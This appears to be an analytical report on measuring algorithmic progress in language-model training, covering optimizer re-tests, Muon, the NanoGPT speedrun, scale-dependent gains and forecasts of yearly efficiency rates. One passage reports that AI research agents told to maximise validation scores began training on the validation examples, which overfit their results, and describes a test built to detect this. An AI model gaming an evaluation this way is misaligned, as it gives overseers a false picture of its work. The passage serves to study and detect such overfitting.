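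Researchers measure such a speed-up as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need as the new one to reach the same target loss. Two runs rarely end at the same loss, so Wen and colleagues trained models with AdamW on several amounts of text, fitted a curve to the final losses, and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match each rival optimiser. With model size held constant, the ratio of AdamW's tokens to the rival's is also the ratio of their training compute.

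### Why a small difference in loss looks like a large saving

Researchers often describe the relation between loss and compute as

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C the training compute, and A and α constants fitted to the data. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The remainder, L − E, is the reducible loss. If a new method lowers the reducible loss by a fraction d at equal compute, then

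compute-equivalent gain = (1 / (1 − d))^(1/α)

With α = 0.05, the outer exponent is 20, and tiny differences grow accordingly.

| Cut in reducible loss | Extra compute the old method needs to match it | Compute the new method saves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 2% |
| 1% | 22% | 18% |
| 2% | 50% | 33% |
| 3.4% | 100% | 50% |

The exponent of 0.05 comes from fits that leave out E, so it describes the total loss. For example, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, fitted AdamW's loss as 2.608 × C^(−0.054). If the total loss is 3.0 and E is 1.5, a 1 per cent cut in total loss is a 2 per cent cut in reducible loss. The exponent for the reducible part is also twice as large, at 0.10, so the gain is still about 1.22. Combining the 2 per cent cut with an exponent of 0.05 would wrongly give 1.50.

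Chance alone produces differences of the size in the table's first row. Two runs that differ only in their random seed, which determines the starting parameters and often the order of the data, end at slightly different losses. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) found seed noise worth about 1.2 per cent of compute in experiments on very small models. With that much noise, a researcher who tries 100 equally good variants once each and reports the best can expect it to look about 3 per cent better by luck.

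Badly chosen settings distort the comparison far more. In one example from Wen and colleagues, AdamW's loss on a small model fell from 3.298 to 3.263 when they lengthened the warm-up phase and halved the batch size. If loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.05, achieving that 1.1 per cent reduction through compute alone would take 24 per cent more of it. A new optimizer that was no better than AdamW with the improved settings could therefore have shown a 24 per cent compute gain over AdamW with the original ones.

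### Untuned baselines

Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur (2019) borrowed Bailey's format and his complaint about untuned rivals in *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning*. The problem is particularly clear in research on optimizers, where many papers took their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. That improvement is as large as most of the claimed speed-ups. Soap's inventors, who had tuned AdamW separately, claimed a speed-up of 1.4 times, which was the smallest claim and the closest to the re-test result.

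Tuning the baseline does not always make a comparison fair. The inventors of the Sophia optimizer tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. Using properly shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up from Sophia on models below 500 million parameters.

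Giving both methods identical settings can favour one of them. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) proposes a change to how Muon, a newer optimizer, applies weight decay, which pulls parameters slightly towards zero at every step. Under the new rule, the decay weakens as the learning rate falls. The original experiments used the same settings with and without the rule, so that the rule would be the only deliberate difference, and the new version performed better at every model size.

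Xin repeated the comparison in 81 small runs on a single graphics processor. At shared settings, the new rule lowered the loss by 0.035 bits per byte of text, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.52. When Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each rule, the difference shrank to 0.0026 bits per byte, a gain of 1.03. The shared weight decay had been too strong for both rules, but it harmed the new one less because that rule applies only about 73 per cent as much decay over a whole run. Most of the new rule's advantage came from this weaker decay, which the old rule can match with a lower setting.

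The remaining 3 per cent seems to be real, since the new rule did better in all four pairs of runs with matched seeds. It may also grow with model size. In a slightly simpler analysis, the difference after tuning rose from 0.0036 at 1.9 million active parameters to 0.0051 at 15 million. But Xin had only one seed at each of the two larger sizes, and some of the best settings there lay outside the tested range. Tuning small models and extrapolating the settings would not have been a reliable substitute for tuning the larger ones. At the largest size, the results were up to 0.0020 worse with extrapolated settings, which is a large part of the difference under test.

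### Runs compared too early or in the wrong unit

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the loss drops markedly as they do. A run interrupted halfway therefore looks worse than a shorter run planned to finish at that point. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) found that several papers on efficient training had made the mistake of using interrupted runs as baselines.

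Suppose a new method takes a fifth less time per step than the baseline. Both run for 100,000 steps and end at similar losses, so its developers claim a 1.25-fold speed-up. But when the new method finished, the baseline still had a fifth of its schedule left and its learning rate was still high. If loss falls as a power of training length with an exponent of 0.05, a baseline scheduled to finish at that moment would have ended with a loss only 1.1 per cent above that of the full-length run. The new method therefore gave no speed-up if its own final loss was also 1.1 per cent above the full-length baseline's, a gap many readers would accept as "similar".

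The opposite mistake is to count steps when the new method's steps take longer. Some methods, for instance, calculate the loss on a large batch of examples but train only on the most informative ones. This reduces the number of steps, but the computer still has to process the examples it discards. Counting operations is better but ignores the time spent moving data, and clock time varies between machines. Kaddour and colleagues therefore timed a step of each method on one reference machine and multiplied that time by the number of steps.

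They used this measure to test six methods: two that skip or copy layers of the model, two that select training examples, and the optimizers Lion and Sophia. They trained two older language models, BERT and T5, for the equivalent of 6, 12 and 24 hours on a single processor, tuned every method, and let the learning rate decay fully within each budget. After 24 hours, none of the six clearly beat the plain baseline on language tasks. Lion and Sophia did worse, scoring 71.4 and 72.3 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, against 77.9 for the baseline at the same numerical precision.

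Layer stacking, which trains a shallow model first and then copies its layers to make a deeper one, did help in short runs. On T5 it scored 38.9 after six hours, compared with 34.2 for the baseline. After 24 hours it still scored 38.9, and the baseline had reached 39.5. A paper that reported only the six-hour result would have described a real speed-up that disappears within a day. The models were small and the runs short by current standards, so these results can't rule out that some of the six methods help elsewhere.

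### Ten optimizers against a tuned AdamW

Wen and colleagues ran the most thorough re-test of optimizers. They tuned AdamW and ten rivals on models of 130 million, 300 million and 520 million parameters, changing one setting at a time until no change noticeably improved the loss. They also varied the amount of training text, from the usual 20 tokens per parameter to 160. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, where a full search would have taken too much compute, they predicted the best settings from the results on smaller models.

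No optimizer trained models more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, treat each layer's parameters as a matrix rather than as separate numbers, and they were about 1.3 times as fast on the smaller models. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup had fallen to about 1.1 times and no longer improved benchmark scores. AdamW averaged 67.15 across ten benchmarks and Muon averaged 66.98. The ranking depended on the amount of training text. Muon led at up to four times the usual amount, but Soap and another matrix method, Kron, overtook it at eight times. Loss curves also crossed during training, so comparing the optimizers early could have given the wrong ranking.

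### Muon, a gain that survived

Muon is the best-tested exception to this record of shrinking claims. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced it in 2024. For each weight matrix, Muon keeps a running average of the gradients, which indicate how the parameters should change. A few strong directions usually dominate this average. Muon replaces it with a matrix that keeps the same directions but gives them all roughly equal strength. The model therefore also learns along directions that would otherwise receive very small updates. Muon approximates the equalised matrix with five rounds of matrix multiplication. AdamW still handles the parameters that don't fit this scheme, such as the tables that turn tokens into numbers.

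The claim of a twofold gain comes from Liu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They first found that Muon's advantage shrank in larger models, then restored it by adding weight decay and adjusting the step size to the shape of each matrix. They then trained models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Muon matched AdamW with about 52 per cent of the compute, a 1.9-fold gain. They had searched for AdamW's best settings and reused them for Muon, so any unfairness in tuning should have favoured AdamW. By the conversion above, the whole gain comes from a loss about 3.5 per cent lower than AdamW's.

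Later studies agree that Muon is faster but not by how much. The gains below are over AdamW.

| Study | Muon's gain | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | About 1.9 | Settings tuned for AdamW and reused for Muon |
| *Muon* (2025) | 1.9 to 2.1 | Step sizes matched to AdamW's so that settings could carry over |
| *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) | 1.1 to 1.2, in tokens | Advantage holds or grows with larger batches |
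| Wen and colleagues | About 1.3, falling to 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters | Each optimizer tuned separately; settings predicted at the largest size |
| Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* | About 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters | Tuned at the smallest size; settings scaled by formula |

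The last two studies disagree about whether Muon's gain persists as models grow. Qiu and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers chose poor settings for their larger models. When Qiu and colleagues scaled Muon's learning rate and weight decay by a rule that works well for AdamW, its gain at 1.4 billion parameters dropped below 1.1. With their own rules, the gain stayed near 1.4, and doubling or halving the settings brought no improvement for either optimizer. The difference between gains of 1.1 and 1.4 corresponds to only about 1.2 per cent of the loss, so modest errors in the settings could explain it. Qiu and colleagues have the better evidence that Muon's gain can persist, but both studies tested only models far smaller than those the compute thresholds cover.

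Wen and colleagues extrapolated further and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Developers' choices since then suggest otherwise. Moonshot used a variant of Muon for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it, and Xin adds Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Companies are unlikely to risk runs of this size on an optimizer that performs worse. But their adoption does not show how large the gain is, because measuring it would require an equally well-tuned AdamW run at the same scale.

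Liu and colleagues trained one larger pair of models, each with 16 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon version scored higher than the AdamW version on a programming test (37.2 against 29.3) but lower on a broad reasoning test (43.2 against 45.3). They made this comparison partway through a 5.7-trillion-token schedule, before the learning rate had fully decayed, so it is weaker evidence than their runs on smaller models.

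Muon's extra arithmetic takes little time. In tests by NVIDIA, each chip training Kimi K2 performed 1,051 trillion operations per second with AdamW and 1,080 trillion with Muon. Muon's total includes 51 trillion for the optimizer's own matrix multiplications, which leaves 1,029 trillion for the model itself, about 2 per cent fewer than with AdamW. On a smaller model, Qwen3 30B, the corresponding drop was about 4 per cent. A 1.4-fold gain in tokens would thus become a gain of about 1.35- to 1.37-fold in time.

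If efficiency triples each year, a 1.4-fold gain equals less than four months of progress, about half as much as the claimed twofold gain. Developers already use Muon widely, so the measured trend should by now include much of its effect.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Jordan also started the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The model must reach a validation loss (the loss on text held back from training) of 3.28 or lower. Ecosyste.ms' *modded-nanogpt* reproduces the contest's instructions, which let anyone with the hardware download the code and repeat the current record with a few commands.

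The NanoGPT speedrun started in 2024 from a run of 45 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the time fell to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) described a record of 81.2 seconds. Three students had improved the time by 0.6 seconds after dozens of failed experiments. In June, *@ypwang61* (Wang, 2026) reported that an AI-driven project had reached 77.34 seconds.

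The training time has therefore fallen about 35-fold in a little over two years. This is not a 35-fold compute-equivalent gain, because contestants also saved time with 8-bit arithmetic and faster communication between processors, neither of which reduces the operation count. They have also optimised everything for one small model and one target loss. Still, some of the improvements have proved useful elsewhere. Andrej Karpathy, whose code provided the 45-minute baseline, said in January 2026 that many recent gains in his separate project nanochat came from the speedrun. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he says it costs about $73 to beat the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests, which the speedrun contestants had not been tuning for.

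A separate track of the contest lets contestants change only the optimizer and related settings, and the winner is the entry that needs the fewest steps, regardless of how long they take. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how two AI coding agents worked on this track for about two weeks, making some 10,000 runs and using about 14,000 processor-hours. They cut the record by 2 per cent, from 2,990 steps to 2,930, by combining and tuning known methods. When the company required new ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline.

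The agents also repeated some of the human researchers' mistakes. They did not always retune the learning rate when they tried a new optimizer, and one of them often stopped runs before the learning rate had come down. These errors can make a method look either worse or better than it is.

### Choices fitted to the validation set

When ten thousand runs are scored on the same validation text, some changes will score well because they happen to suit that text, and a search that keeps whatever scores best will collect them. Contests require repeated runs to guard against lucky random seeds. For example, an OpenAI contest accepted a record only if it beat the previous one by at least 0.005 nats, a unit of loss, with less than a 1 per cent probability that the result was due to chance, according to *Record submissions*. But repeated runs on the same validation text cannot detect a method that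 has been fitted to it.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes a test for overfitting to a validation set, using AI research agents. One agent searches for the best model and sees its validation scores. A second summarises the winning strategy in a very short prompt. A third, which has never seen the validation data or the first agent's code, tries to reproduce the result from the prompt and the training data. The prompt is long enough to describe a sound method, such as a known optimizer with a certain batch size, but too short to hold thousands of accidental details of the validation set.

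The reasoning has a mathematical basis. If there are only M possible descriptions, fixed in advance, then with probability 1 − δ the accuracy of every model they produce on n validation examples differs from its true accuracy by at most

√( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

In one version of the experiment, the searching agent learned only whether each attempt had improved on the best so far. With 50 attempts and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible feedback records. The bound depends only on the logarithm of this number, M, so with 5,000 validation examples it is still only 4.7 percentage points.

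Bertran and colleagues ran ordinary searches on eight datasets, including one for language models, and found no sign of overfitting. Scores on data the agents never saw closely followed the validation scores. Given prompts of 32 tokens, the third agent came within 5 per cent of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

They then told the agents to maximise the validation score above all else and gave them direct access to the validation examples. Some agents began training on those examples. Of 102 models that set a new best score, 38 did more than 10 per cent better on the validation data than on unseen data. The third agent, now given prompts of 128 tokens, failed to reproduce any of those 38, so the test caught every case of serious overfitting. It also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64, which were false alarms.

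The test is good at exposing blatant exploitation, but it is too coarse for most disputes about optimizers. It allows a shortfall of up to 5 per cent in the reproduced result, and at an exponent of 0.05, a 5 per cent difference in loss corresponds to a factor of 2.8 in compute. The twofold gain claimed for Muon would fall within that margin. To check a gain of that size for overfitting, researchers need to repeat the tuned comparison, with several seeds, on text that was not used to develop the method.

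## Whether a gain holds at larger scale and adds up across the field

Controlled re-tests of single training methods usually find gains of tens of per cent, such as Muon's 1.4-fold gain. Estimates for the whole field are far larger. The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that better methods made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient in roughly a decade. Forecasts of how fast a compute threshold erodes depend on such field-wide figures, so it matters how such a large gain could come from many small ones.

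### How Ho and colleagues reached 22,000

Nobody measured a 22,000-fold gain directly. Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on standard collections of text, and recorded each model's size, training data and publication date. They then fitted a scaling law with an added term for time. In simplified form it is

L = A / (N × e^(pt))^α + B / (D × e^(qt))^β

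where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the date in years. A, B, α and β are constants, and p and q are the yearly rates at which parameters and data become more effective. In this equation, a later model behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the yearly rate for compute is p + q.

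The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Ho and colleagues obtained a 22,000-fold gain by extending such a trend from 2014 to 2023, although later papers often give the period as 2012 to 2023. Compounding magnifies the uncertainty, so that over nine years the ends of the confidence interval correspond to gains of about 190-fold and 17-million-fold.

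Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive and noted that they had not observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. Their method could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. Developers had also introduced new methods and larger budgets at the same time, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. The equation also assumes that a year of progress brings the same proportional gain to a small training run as to a large one.

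The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, was the largest single innovation of the period. Ho and colleagues estimated its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That leaves a factor of about 3,000 for everything else. Reaching that factor would take 24 separate gains of Muon's size, and their effects would all have to multiply.

### Small gains that fall short of their product

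In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the missing gains by experiment. They started from a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Change from older to newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
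|---|---|
| Moving normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, to before each layer | 1.87 |
| Optimizer: plain gradient descent to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position in the text | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function, which shapes each layer's output | 1.17 |
| Simpler form of normalisation (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05 |

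Together, the tested changes gave a less than tenfold gain. They included the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at this small scale, whereas multiplying the separately measured gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

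The shortfall was about as large when only the changes made since the first Transformers were counted. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Going by the separate tests, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare the separate tests to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it may run worse than it did in a Model T because the rest of the car doesn't suit it. A test that swaps in one old part therefore measures this mismatch as well as the part's own weakness.

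The exact shortfall is uncertain. The figures of 7.9 and 1.33 come from curves fitted to many runs. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead, they got 5.9 and 2.7. The 2.7 is not far below the predicted 3.55, but both methods gave less than the product. A developer who combines five published techniques, each worth 1.2 on its own, would expect a gain of 2.5 by multiplication, but measuring the real gain requires comparing a run that uses all five with a matched baseline that uses none.

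Some changes were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers: about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, up to 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even if these gains all multiplied with the measured 7.9, the total would be about 76, or roughly 1/290 of 22,000.

### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then asked whether the missing gains appear only in larger runs. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, and fitted a curve to the best loss that each design reached at each amount of compute. The Transformer's advantage grew steadily:

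| Point of comparison | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Loss that the Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP | 7.9 |
| Loss that the Transformer reaches with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP | 29 |
| Compute of leading models in 2017 (extrapolated) | About 77 |

The two designs have scaling curves of different steepness. If the reducible loss falls as C^(−a) for the old method and as C^(−b) for the new one, then

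compute-equivalent gain ∝ C^(b/a − 1)

where C is the compute used with the new method. When the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for the retro Transformer, so the gain grows as C^0.33 and roughly doubles each time compute rises tenfold. The modern Transformer's exponent was only slightly higher, at 0.093, which suggests that the newer components help about equally at all scales. The choice of optimizer also made little difference to the slope.

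A second scale-dependent gain came from changing how developers split compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow at about the same rate, a rule named after their Chinchilla model. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula that puts the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule at a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. These figures assume that developers had followed the earlier advice, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they had.

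Extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023, the gains combine as follows:

| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the 2020 division of compute | 352 |
| Switch to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural way to divide gains that multiply. The reconstruction is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better tokenizers and many small untested improvements could explain the gap, but so could a modest error in the extrapolation.

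### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest Transformer run in these experiments took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6 × N × D formula. The 2023 figure lies at about 65,000 times that compute. The curves fit the small runs very closely, but that is only weak evidence that they hold at the larger scale.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain depends on the difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents. They kept the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed and changed the difference by 25 per cent in each direction, which moves an exponent by less than 0.007. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. At the top of that range, the known innovations explain more than the whole 22,000, and at the bottom they leave a factor of 45 unexplained. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain is much firmer than the total, because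 it held in every case.

The comparison also depends on the LSTM being well tuned. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers but published little about scaling LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might improve the LSTM's slope. They chose learning rates for both designs from short trials with 5 per cent of the usual amount of text, which can pick the wrong setting. But they also trained on passages of only 128 tokens, which probably favoured the LSTM, because Transformers tend to have their greatest advantage on long texts.

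Anson Ho, a first author of the 22,000-fold estimate, discusses these results in a 2026 newsletter essay for Epoch AI. He finds it plausible that scale-dependence explains much of the measured progress, but he calls the extrapolation heroic and adds that how fast the gain grows may itself change with scale. Repeating the experiments at 10^20 or 10^21 FLOP would settle much more than analysing the small runs further.

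### What a small test can hide

A gain measured in small runs can greatly understate the gain at the frontier. Comparing the two designs only at 10^15 FLOP would have shown a gain of about 8 times for the Transformer. Mixture-of-experts models may be another example. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two papers that estimate their gain, one at 7 times for 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20 times for 10^20 FLOP. In both papers, the gain grows with compute. The estimates differ widely, but if either is right, the fixed factor of 2 in the reconstruction is too low.

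Small runs can also exaggerate gains. For example, some optimizer gains shrink as models grow. Forethought cites a study of data filtering, the removal of low-quality text before training. Filtering helped at low compute, but its benefit shrank as compute rose, until it was better not to filter. This may be because a small model has limited capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb poor text along with good.

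The 2020 advice on dividing compute shows how serious such a mistake can be. Later researchers traced the error partly to a warm-up phase that was the same length for every run and partly to the small size of the original experiments. In models that small, the parameters that Kaplan and colleagues left out of their count were a large share of the total. Their rule performed almost as well as the later one within the range they tested, and wasted a lot of compute only at larger scales.

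A test at one size doesn't show how the gain changes with scale. A scaling ladder, with matched runs at several amounts of compute, shows whether the gain is growing, steady or shrinking. Forecasts based on it are much more reliable for a tenfold increase in compute beyond the largest run than for a hundred-thousandfold increase.

Scale-dependent gains also go mostly to those who can afford large runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold. Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip performance about every two years, implies a 32-fold gain over ten years. A university group with a small budget may therefore have gained more from better chips than from better methods, while the largest developers gained thousands-fold from the same published ideas. A rate of progress estimated for the whole field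 therefore can't be applied to a small developer without adjustment.

### Better data or better algorithms

Most of these estimates count any change that lowers the compute needed as "algorithmic progress", including better training text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that data explains most of the measured progress. Developers trained early language models on lightly cleaned web pages. They now filter their text heavily, balance its sources and add large amounts of synthetic text, written by other models and aimed at the tasks they care about. Millidge allows that changes in method, including reinforcement learning and the Muon optimiser, have begun to matter more.

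Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the gains from newer data and newer training recipes separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe and one public collection of text. They used combinations of the two to train models with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different texts are not comparable. At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7.

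Changing both together gave a gain of about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over the six years. This is again well below the 44-fold gain that multiplying the separate gains would give.

The split between data and method could differ in large models. Patel and Han point out that careful filtering probably helps small models most, and that many changes in method served mainly to keep very large runs stable, a benefit that small runs cannot show. The choice of benchmarks matters too. A 2020 collection rich in scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code did worse than the 2019 web text, perhaps because the ten benchmarks mostly resemble ordinary web prose. The experiment also left out synthetic text and all training after the main run.

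The distinction matters for a forecast because a published algorithm is available to anyone who reads the paper, whereas a developer can keep a well-prepared dataset private. Filtering also has a limit, since most of the collections that Patel and Han used are selections from the same archive of web pages.

### Why statistical estimates of the yearly rate differ

Even with perfect measurements, the yearly rate of efficiency improvement would depend on which method is used as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that are identical except that each is trained with more compute than the last. The series becomes about 63 per cent more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage over them grows with compute. But it is always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so measured against those, its yearly improvement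 is zero.

A regulator who used the 63 per cent rate to assess a fixed threshold would expect the compute needed to match last year's model to fall by more than a third. In the example, it stays the same because nobody has invented anything. Measuring against a recent model avoids this error.

Statistical estimates also exaggerate progress if researchers underestimate the effect of compute, because they divide the improvement over time by the improvement that extra compute or data would have brought. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how this could have happened to the estimate of 8.4 months. The fitted equation assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. In reality, some have better methods, and developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work.

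The bias can run in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the estimated effect of data includes some of the methods' effect, and the equation understates progress. If better methods let developers succeed with less data, the estimated effect of data is too small, and the equation overstates progress. Whitfill simulated the problem with a true rate of progress of 45 per cent a year. A correlation of +0.5 between data and method quality produced an estimate of 16.5 per cent, and −0.5 produced one of 93 per cent.

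To gauge roughly how large the bias is, Whitfill compares two values of β, the exponent that describes how loss falls with more data. Experiments that held the method fixed gave about 0.37, while the historical fit gave about 0.04. Dividing by an exponent nine times too small would make the growth rate nine times too high. Correcting for this would reduce a gain of 2.7-fold a year to about 12 per cent a year. Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, since the two values could differ for many other reasons.

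The full correction is probably too large. Patel and Han set the compute for each run themselves, so their experiment avoids this kind of selection. On a logarithmic scale, their rate of 1.57 is about four times the corrected rate but less than half the original rate, so some overstatement in the original remains plausible. However, a benchmark experiment that includes data does not measure quite the same thing as a historical fit to losses.

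An estimate based on newer models has a similar sensitivity. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. They then related a model's capability S to its training compute C by

S = k × ln C + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b the quality of the model's methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Their central values, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, give about 6-fold a year.

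The value of k comes from only 12 models, from three generations of Meta's Llama family. Used separately, the first two generations imply 5-fold and 4-fold a year, and the third implies 20-fold. With so few models, the plausible range runs from 1 to 50. The method also assumes that k is constant over time, which rules out a steeper slope like the one the Transformer seems to have brought.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

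Catching up is easy to confuse with moving the frontier. Catching up means reaching a capability that some model already has, with less compute than that model needed. Moving the frontier means using the same compute as the current best model to train a better one. Catching up should be faster because followers know the goal is reachable, can read about some of the methods, and can train on an existing model's outputs. If they do train on those outputs, that model's own compute needs to be counted separately.

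Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. For each of several scores on a widely used index of benchmarks, he fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and almost 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines. His overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200.

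One critic objected that the result depended on two models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1. The critic argued that their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look like a breakthrough by comparison. When Scher repeated the analysis without these models, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. The critic then accepted that the objection was overstated.

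The weighted average is still fragile, so the median is the safer figure. Among the nine score levels that count towards the average, the yearly fall ranges from 9-fold to 30,000-fold. Leaving out the level with the steepest fall would reduce the average from 57 to about 25. Grok 3 was the first model to reach that level, in February 2025. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less compute by the available estimates, and no method improves that much in a week.

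Even the median may overstate lasting progress. Developers of later models had more chance to tune for the benchmarks in the index, and many later models use extra compute while answering, which the training total omits. But the critic also thought 3-fold a year was too low for catching up, and forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the following year on the same index. The two sides disagreed more about the method than about the likely result.

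### Choosing a rate for a forecast

Several researchers have tried to combine the evidence. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho's best guess is an efficiency gain of 10-fold a year across all training, including the stages after the main run, with an 80 per cent range of 2- to 50-fold. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from day to day. As one check, he compares two OpenAI models trained with similar compute several years apart. The newer model's higher score on a general knowledge test implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

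*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) pools four estimates of the factor by which efficiency grows each year, expressed as natural logarithms: 1.17 from the falling price of running open models, 0.99 from the 8.4-month halving time, 0.92 from image recognition, and 0.09 from the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale. The first estimate has half the weight and the others a sixth each, so the weighted average is 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year.

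The weighting suits Tadepalli's aim of finding out how quickly AI systems become cheaper to run, but it suits training thresholds less well. Equal weights on the three training estimates alone would give a result just under 2-fold. The pool also relies on an earlier version of the work by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the total gain was 6,930. The later figure is 3,360, but the scale-independent part is 2.6 in both versions.

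Similar figures do not always confirm one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares an 8-month halving time for the compute needed in the main training run, a guess of a 4-fold yearly gain by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a 3-fold yearly fall in the cost of running finished models after allowing for cheaper hardware. The first and last figures measure different things, so their agreement could easily be a coincidence.

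The table expresses the estimates in comparable terms. The last column gives the time it would take for the compute needed to reach a fixed capability to fall tenfold, which is the factor separating the American and European thresholds. The ranges vary from statistical intervals to personal judgements, so their widths are not directly comparable.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Range | Time for a tenfold fall |
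|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Data and recipes in small runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.5–1.65 | 5 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations at rising compute, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 1.8–2.6 | 3 years |
| Tadepalli | Pool of training and running costs | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 | 2.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss after the main training run, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 | 2 years 4 months |
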